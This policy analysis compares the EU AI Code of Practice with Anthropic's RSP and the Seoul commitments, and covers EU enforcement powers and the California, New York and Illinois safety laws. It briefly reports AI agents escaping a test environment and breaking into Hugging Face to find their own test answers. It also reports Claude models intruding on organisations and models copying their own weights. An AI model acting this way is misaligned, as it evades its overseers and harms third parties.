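Signatories of the Code must also leave a safety margin. The sixfold margin in Anthropic's first RSP allowed for a model becoming more capable between tests. Signatories must allow for that as well as the possibility that the tests missed some of the model's abilities and that people will find ways around the safeguards.

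Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. The measure has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, so each has accepted a stricter rule on this point than its own voluntary framework contains.

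Commitments 5 and 6 cover safeguards. For safety, companies can choose from a list of examples, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, monitoring what users ask, or giving access only to vetted customers. The safeguards they choose must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

The Code is more specific about security. Each company decides which attackers it intends to keep out, but they must at least include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code counts a model that tries to copy its own weights as an insider. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief could download the better one.

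Commitment 7 requires the company to write a Safety and Security Model Report, in which it justifies in detail why a particular model's risks are acceptable and names the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must include all the test results that bear on the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's output from each relevant test, so that officials can check whether the company's summary is fair. The company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

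### Beside Seoul and Anthropic's first RSP

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the best comparison because it came before all the public rules.

| Code of Practice, July 2025 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1: a framework with thresholds, safeguards, forecasts and named responsibilities | II, III and VI: thresholds, safeguards and internal roles; no forecasts | Thresholds and safeguards for ASL-3, with a staff member reporting to the board |
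| Measure 4.1: measurable tiers and a safety margin | II: thresholds for intolerable risk, with monitoring of how close models are | ASL-3 threshold, with a sixfold margin in effective compute |
| Measure 4.2: proceed only if the risk is acceptable | IV: stop if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | Pause training or delay deployment until safeguards are ready |
| Commitment 5: safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them | III: explain how the company will choose safeguards | Misuse detection, prompt repairs and expert red-teaming at ASL-3 |
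| Commitment 6: security against insiders and well-funded criminals | III: protecting unreleased weights given as an example | Security against criminals and terrorists; theft by states made expensive |
| Commitment 7: a report on each model for the AI Office | VII: public reporting, with withheld details shared as appropriate | Test results for the board, published where possible |
| Appendix 3.5: outside evaluators, with two exceptions | I and VIII: consider outside tests as appropriate, and explain outsiders' role | Outside audits only as an early idea for ASL-4 |

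The companies had already accepted much of the structure, as the first five rows show. In the last two rows, the Code adds a public body and independent testers to a process that was mostly internal to the company under the RSP.

Point (2)(d) of Measure 1.1 is closer to the Seoul commitments than the table suggests. Under it, a company describes "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments covers "how, if at all" outsiders are involved in assessing a company's models and framework. The Code's narrower focus on the decision itself is more useful, but a company could still satisfy either provision by writing that nobody outside has any influence.

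### Where the Code goes further

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Before the Code, companies had mostly chosen for themselves which risks to assess. Cohere, for example, has signed the Code, but its safety framework mainly covers problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs. If Cohere develops a model with systemic risk, it will have to assess all four of the Code's risks.

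Companies must also show the AI Office more than they show the public. Under Measure 1.4, they must give it an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of approving it. They may remove material from a Model Report only where national security law requires it. That exception could matter for American developers, given how quickly the US government interrupted AISI's access in September 2026.

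These deadlines would have settled part of the dispute over the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Today the AI Office would expect a full report by the day of release. It can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company has given it an interim report. The Code sets no equivalent deadline for disclosure to the public.

The Code also adds forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous capability. These are new for most companies, though OpenAI was already planning in 2023 to make them. A company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions. If accurate, the forecasts could warn regulators a year or two ahead. But a company has some reason to predict a late date, since an early one raises questions about whether its safeguards will be ready.

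At least once a year, each company must check whether its Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily in 2024, when it reviewed the RSP's first year. Companies must notify the AI Office of their Framework and any updates to it, but officials would have to ask for the yearly assessment.

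The rules on outside evaluators are the biggest step beyond the early frameworks. Before release, independent experts must test the model for each systemic risk, with enough time and access. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, and says evaluators may need a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, companies must give some evaluators free access to continue testing, and may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

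A company can skip the testing before release in two cases. The first is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then treat its own results as more uncertain. The second is when the new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Any model released before July 2025 can serve as that reference, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. No regulator had approved those older models, so the company's earlier judgement of their safety still counts.

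### A biological threshold, step by step

Suppose a company adopts the threshold Anthropic used in May 2025, which a model reaches if it could help people with basic training make biological weapons. The test and figures below are invented, but the steps come from the Code.

1. The company writes the tier into its Framework and makes it measurable. It will ask biology graduates to plan the production of a virus, half of them with the model and half with only the internet. A model reaches the tier if it cuts serious errors by 50%. At that point it will need filters on dangerous biology and stronger security. The company expects to reach the next tier, help for expert teams, in one to two years.
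2. It runs the trial before release with a version that doesn't refuse requests, and outside evaluators test the same version. Graduates with the model make 60% fewer serious errors, so the model has reached the tier.
3. The company switches on its filters and hires people to attack them. They find a way through after six hours, and the company repairs it. AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so the company has to allow for somebody finding another.
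4. It decides that its monitoring would probably catch an attacker first, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. In the Model Report, it gives the results with and without filters, random samples from the tests, the evaluators' reports and its reasons for going ahead. It adds that the reasoning would fail if a reliable method of defeating the filters began to circulate online. The AI Office receives all this by the day of release.

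The AI Act alone would have required the company to evaluate the model and mitigate the risk. The Code makes it harder to do this badly. For example, a company that blocked only requests containing the word "weapon" would have to try to bypass its own filter and report how quickly it succeeded.

But the company still defined the tier. It chose the graduates, the task and the 50% threshold, and decided what counted as acceptable. With a 70% threshold, the same results would have put the model below the tier.

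The Code limits where a company can set the tier. Under the Seoul commitments, a company could have declared the risk intolerable only when a model makes a virus with no human help. Under the Code, biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people, and a company has to explain how its tiers address that. Coaching a novice would clearly lower those barriers. But the Code does not define "significantly", so the AI Office and a company could disagree about the 50% figure without either misreading the text.

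### How much of this companies already did

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for industry precedents for the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. They went through the commitments measure by measure and collected relevant passages from the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta.

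For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters mainly assembled practices that already existed somewhere in the industry, and it weakens the argument that the Code contains measures no developer would adopt voluntarily.

The study by Stelling and colleagues doesn't show that most companies already complied. A passage in a company's document can be relevant to a measure but commit the company to much less, and a published promise is not evidence that the company kept it. Stelling and colleagues did not set out to judge legal compliance. They also worked from the March draft, which the chairs later shortened from 16 safety commitments to ten.

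CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the final chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Both conclusions can be right, because five companies may each have a sentence about outside testing while none of them promises to do everything in Appendix 3.5 for every major model. Much of what is new in the Code is that each signatory commits to all of these practices at once. SaferAI's scores for the company frameworks are consistent with this, since most companies scored far below what they could have reached by copying their rivals' best practices.

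### Complaints from both sides

Model providers had places in the general meetings and also had their own workshops with the chairs for each round of drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had documented the lobbying over the Act, complained in April 2025 that this gave the largest companies privileged access.

The AI Office had announced the arrangement in advance, describing providers as the Code's "main addressees" and promising to share minutes with everyone in the general meetings. It makes sense to ask a company whether a test is feasible before requiring it, but the workshops also gave companies a better chance than anyone else to argue directly to the drafters for removing a clause. By the third draft the chairs were planning dedicated workshops for other groups too, but only one round of drafting remained.

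It is harder to tell whether the access changed the text, because the drafts rarely attribute changes to companies or anyone else. The final Code is looser than the first draft on several points that companies had reason to care about, such as publication and the AI Office's possible role in authorising a release. But it kept the duty to bring in outside evaluators and the ban on going ahead with unacceptable risks.

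The industry's main complaint was that the Code required too much. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that on 18 July Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Meta's complaint is fair for some of the details. Article 55 does not mention forecasts of future capabilities, or a requirement to tell the AI Office which techniques a company plans to use to develop a model over the next six months. The complaint is weaker for the Framework itself, because in Recital 114 of the Act legislators suggested "putting in place risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes", and a safety framework is such a policy. The Code is also voluntary, so Meta could still comply with Article 55 in another way.

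The chairs' closing statement covers some of the same ground as Kaplan's, though they published it eight days earlier. In the copy on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They defend its demands partly on the grounds that few companies would face them. They had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to between five and 15 providers. But the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, and duties that are reasonable for Google could be excessive for a start-up with an ordinary model, so they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test.

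### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Aleph Alpha, which argued in 2023 that the law should not regulate models at all, also signed.

The number is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because many of the 21 do not build models near the frontier. The safety chapter is optional or irrelevant for them unless they develop a much more powerful model.

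xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports. It objected to other parts of the Code, particularly those on copyright, and has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties there. Meta is the most prominent refusal. No Chinese developer is on the list either, although three had made the Seoul commitments.

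Mistral was the most surprising signatory. It had lobbied against rules for models, then missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework and faced no penalty. By signing the Code, it promised to have a Framework for any model with systemic risk and to submit that Framework to the AI Office.

Signing the Code saves a company paperwork and gives it a clearer idea of what officials will expect, but the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Although AI Frontiers writes that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) had reserved that presumption for harmonised standards.

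### Who sets the thresholds, and who can change the text

Companies still set the thresholds, and no official has specified how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The drafters decided which four risks need thresholds, what form those must take and what a company must explain. The AI Office can challenge a weak explanation.

The companies also have some influence over the standard officials will judge them by. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so a mediocre method would qualify if they all accepted it. The Code partly guards against this by requiring many measures to be "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

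A company can rewrite its Framework whenever it likes, but it must record what it changed and why, send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, and still comply with the Code. When Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its RSP in February 2026, its promise under Measure 4.2 of the Code did not change.

No company can edit the Code. The AI Office reviews it and can encourage updates, but the chairs noted in the third draft that signatories would need to sign any updates. In their closing statement, the chairs asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and to allow emergency updates in very rare cases. A company that dislikes a future version could decline to sign it and, like Meta, try to satisfy the AI Office some other way.

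## Enforcement by the EU AI Office since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules had applied for a year, but the AI Office, which supervises the companies on the Commission's behalf, had until then depended on their cooperation. In May, for example, Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. AISI was already testing the model.

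*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four articles of the Act that grant the new powers. Each lets officials use a company's own safety framework in a different way.

| Article | What the Commission can do | How it could use this on a framework |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Obtain the test results behind a claim that a model is below a threshold |
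| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | Repeat the company's test or run a harder one |
| 93 | Order a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Require a safeguard that the company considered unnecessary |
| 101 | Fine the company | Punish a breach of the Act, though not of the framework as such |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, while a start-up with sales of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

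The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules on evaluations and fines. Officials can demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's employees have, and can make the company switch off logging that would record what they do with the model. When they appoint outside experts, they must consider any contracts those experts have had with AI companies in the previous 12 months. That could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, such as METR, which work with the companies under agreements.

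Before fining a company, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases, if the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

The Commission can make a company's own commitments legally binding. Before it issues an order under Article 93, it will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer such commitments. For example, if Anthropic offered to pause training whenever its safeguards were not ready, as its RSP once required, and the Commission made that commitment binding, Anthropic could no longer remove it by publishing a new version of the RSP. If Anthropic broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

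### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the date of 29 August in a law firm's account on Mondaq must be wrong. That date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September.

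More than 30 companies received questions. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

- security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of
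- outside evaluation, meaning how companies have used external experts to test their models
- monitoring of models once they are on the market

The AI Office enclosed guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation. Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that assessing them took a lot of expertise and time.

At first the Commission did not name the companies that received its requests. In September it was unclear whether they included OpenAI and Anthropic, because Agence Europe had reported that most requests went to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. TVN24 reports that Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and companies in China had received questions.

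The answers are not public. On 9 November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions the previous Friday, this time about specific incidents.

### The case that will test the powers

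In July 2026 agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to their own test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet.

Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a Reuters story on Euronext's website. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. The November questions covered the number of incidents, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that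 new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

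The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts the July incidents outside the Commission's powers, since they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Their argument is good because Article 55 covers the risks of developing a model as well as those of releasing and using it, and the reference to development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model already on sale. But no court has ruled on this. The companies could also object that the incidents took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, although the duties already applied.

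The outcome matters for companies beyond these two. Many of the measures in the frameworks of Code of Practice signatories apply before release, such as tests during training and protection against a model that tries to copy itself. If the exemption covers all of these measures, companies could drop them without breaking the law.

The incidents have also exposed a weakness in the duty to report, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

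### Signing the Code and refusing it

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has the same legal duties as Anthropic or Google, and the Commission has the same powers over it. The companies differ in how they prove that they comply.

A signatory can point to the Code to show how it complies with the Act. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were following the Code. It expected other companies to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code, and warned that they might receive more requests for information and access. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when setting a fine.

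Refusing to sign the Code therefore doesn't free Meta from its contents. Mätzler writes that the first requests showed the AI Office expected providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If officials read the law that way, they are judging every provider against the Code. Meta's one advantage is that it can still contest individual measures. If the AI Office asked Meta to forecast when its models would reach a dangerous capability, Meta could reply that Article 55 does not mention forecasts. Anthropic would find it harder to make that argument because it has promised to provide them.

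### When breaking a framework breaks the law

A signatory that breaks its own framework does not automatically break the law. It does break its promise under the Code to follow the framework, but the Code is voluntary. To fine the company for breaching Article 55, the AI Office would have to show that:

1. the model has systemic risk and the Act covers the conduct in question
2. the company failed in one of the article's four duties, such as mitigating systemic risks
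3. it did so intentionally or negligently

How easily the AI Office can enforce a company's safety framework depends on which commitment the company broke. For example, a framework might require filters on dangerous biology once a model can coach a novice in it. If the company releases such a model without the filters, it has left a systemic risk unmitigated, so the AI Office has a strong case under the Act itself.

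Suppose the framework promises outside evaluators 20 days with each model, and the company gives them five. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not mention outside testers, so the company could argue that its own tests were good enough. But in Lisbon, Virkkunen described the use of external experts as an obligation under the AI Act. The AI Office could defend her view by arguing that outside testing is now part of the state of the art because so many companies have promised it in the Code, which would mean that a voluntary promise had helped define a legal duty.

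A company's framework can be useful evidence even where breaking it is not illegal. If the company wrote that a model with a certain ability requires a certain safeguard, it can't easily claim later that nobody foresaw the need, which helps to prove negligence. Companies therefore have a reason to write their frameworks as vaguely as the Code's rule on measurable tiers allows.

A company can also comply fully with its framework and still break the law if the framework is too weak to deal with the risk.

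### Staff, Washington and a preference for dialogue

The AI Office is small for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff at the end of July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit. On either figure, the office has fewer than four safety specialists for each of the ten or so companies that received the safety questions. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

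The office has some help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by 10 September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what companies tell it, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

Pressure from the US government is harder to measure. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The first formal case under the AI Act would be against two more American companies. There is no public evidence that his threats have delayed it, and the Commission fined Google knowing that he objected to such penalties. But a recall would be a much bigger step than a fine, because European businesses use these models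 and there are few European equivalents.

The Commission also prefers to start with dialogue. Its staff had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with companies for a year, and it calls these its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It planned to continue them after August, perhaps hold more, and use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

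### How quickly to use the powers

Before enforcement began, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the office to concentrate its few staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models, and to look at biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a visible accident.

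A second group, including Pour Demain, The Future Society and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders in November. The group wanted the Commission to follow up its own requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. It also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build up the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

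There is a reasonable case for starting slowly. Nobody has yet tested in court what "adequate" cybersecurity means, and losing the first case would weaken later ones. Engineers may also speak more freely in technical meetings if they don't expect their admissions to go into a case file. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as happened with the EU's data protection law. He told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

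These arguments are better reasons to delay fines than to delay evaluations. The Commission can evaluate a model without accusing the company of anything, and the results would show whether the company's report on the model was accurate. Under Article 93, the Commission can also order a company to mitigate a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Without earlier practice, the AI Office would have to learn how to run a compulsory evaluation during an emergency.

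### Who checks, and what follows a breach

Companies still do most of the checking themselves, but the AI Office can now require them to show their evidence and let it test their models. Neither AISI nor the governments behind the Seoul commitments could do that. So far the AI Office has mostly reviewed documents. It has not announced a compulsory evaluation, and ENISA's access to Mythos followed an offer from Anthropic.

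Employees and contractors can report a breach to the office anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and businesses that build products on a model can make a formal complaint about its developer. Members of the public have their own complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties for general-purpose models.

Legally, a breach can lead to an order, a fine or the loss of the European market. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded companies that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, a corrective order or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model. The only consequence for OpenAI and Anthropic had been two rounds of questions, which they had to answer truthfully or risk a fine.

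## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

No US federal law requires AI companies to write or follow a safety framework, but three states have passed laws that do. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives companies longer to prepare their frameworks and audits. A company that breaks its own framework violates California law, but not necessarily EU law.

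### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Ninety-nine senators voted against the proposal, as Butler (2025) recounts in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Butler runs EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed every attempt to override the states.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge them in court and cut off some broadband funding to states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission argued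 in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some state laws. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and Congress had not passed one by the start of December.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws cover. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Trahan now wants states to keep laws that are more protective than the federal one.

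Obernolte and Trahan had already borrowed heavily from California. Their June discussion draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required companies above SB 53's revenue threshold to publish a "frontier AI framework", the term SB 53 uses. It added audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a federal law could override SB 53 and still be stricter.

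The length of any freeze is also disputed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Technology companies reply that differing state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Companies that pass it but have lower revenue have lighter duties, such as reporting incidents. The full text of the law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

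The state defined the harm itself. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
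- a model evading the control of its developer or user

This definition reaches much smaller disasters than Anthropic's first RSP did.

A large developer then has to do the following:

1. Publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects: standards and industry best practice; capability thresholds; mitigations; reviews before release or extensive internal use; outside assessors; updates to the framework; security of unreleased weights; incident response; internal governance; and risks from using its models internally.
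2. Follow that framework.
3. Publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outsiders took part.
4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company proposes.
5. Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

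Most of the ten subjects also appear in the Seoul commitments. Internal use is the main addition, and Stein-Perlman had criticised the companies in 2024 for promising nothing specific about it.

The third duty would have helped in the dispute over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. The law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google might have tried to use that exemption, but it would have been hard to justify for a product that anyone could use.

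SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. No one is known to have been injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in under SB 53, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

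The law also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks. They can report a breach of the framework to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise it internally. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Late amendments removed this protection for contractors, including outside red-teamers.

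Only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its safety framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be at least 3%.

### Why California gave up on a standard of care

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) contains its text, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) compares the two bills.

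| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Detail required | Enough for a third party to check compliance readily | A description of the company's approach |
| Dangerous model | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
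| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his main objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups raised it against SB 53, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model.

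Newsom's other objection, that rules should be based on "empirical evidence and science", fits better, because there was little evidence about what reasonable care with a frontier model would involve. Courts can judge whether a driver was careful because people have a century of experience with cars, but no one had comparable experience of how hard a company should try to bypass its own biology filters before releasing a model. A disclosure law lets the state act before it knows what reasonable care involves, and produces some of the evidence needed to find out.

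Lobbying also weakened the bill. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits from 2030 and set penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee. An earlier version reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) also required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law omits that phrase, and the trade groups thanked legislators for changing the level of detail.

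### What lawmakers took from the expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a report on frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published it as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Legislators cited the report in SB 53 and copied a sentence of its summary almost word for word into the bill's findings.

The companies' frameworks were part of the report's evidence. Bommasani and colleagues quoted developers' own statements that their models were nearing thresholds to show that the risks had grown since the veto. OpenAI, for example, had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. They also noted that many companies had published frameworks. They recommended incentives for developers to "create and follow through on stated safety practices", and SB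 53 requires much the same by law.

But legislators only partly followed the report's motto, "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency is often insufficient without some way to check what companies disclose, and they supported independent assessment, but SB 53 doesn't require audits. They also warned against deciding whom to regulate by the size of the company, yet the law includes a revenue threshold.

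Some of the same people advised California and the EU. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair for the EU Code, helped write the Californian report, and Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who also worked on the Code's safety chapter, reviewed a draft. Similarities between the Code and SB 53 may therefore come from shared advisers rather than directly from a company. One of the report's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later accepted a job as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, but that is poor evidence of how he approached the report.

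### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version in March 2026. It still has a stricter reporting deadline than SB 53, giving companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to disclose an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

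New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. California's legislators removed a provision from their bill that would have given the attorney general a narrower power, to update the definition of a covered developer. The New York office could make the law's general duties more specific, though much will depend on how broadly it interprets its authority. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened a register of large frontier developers, so officials will not have to work out themselves which companies the law covers.

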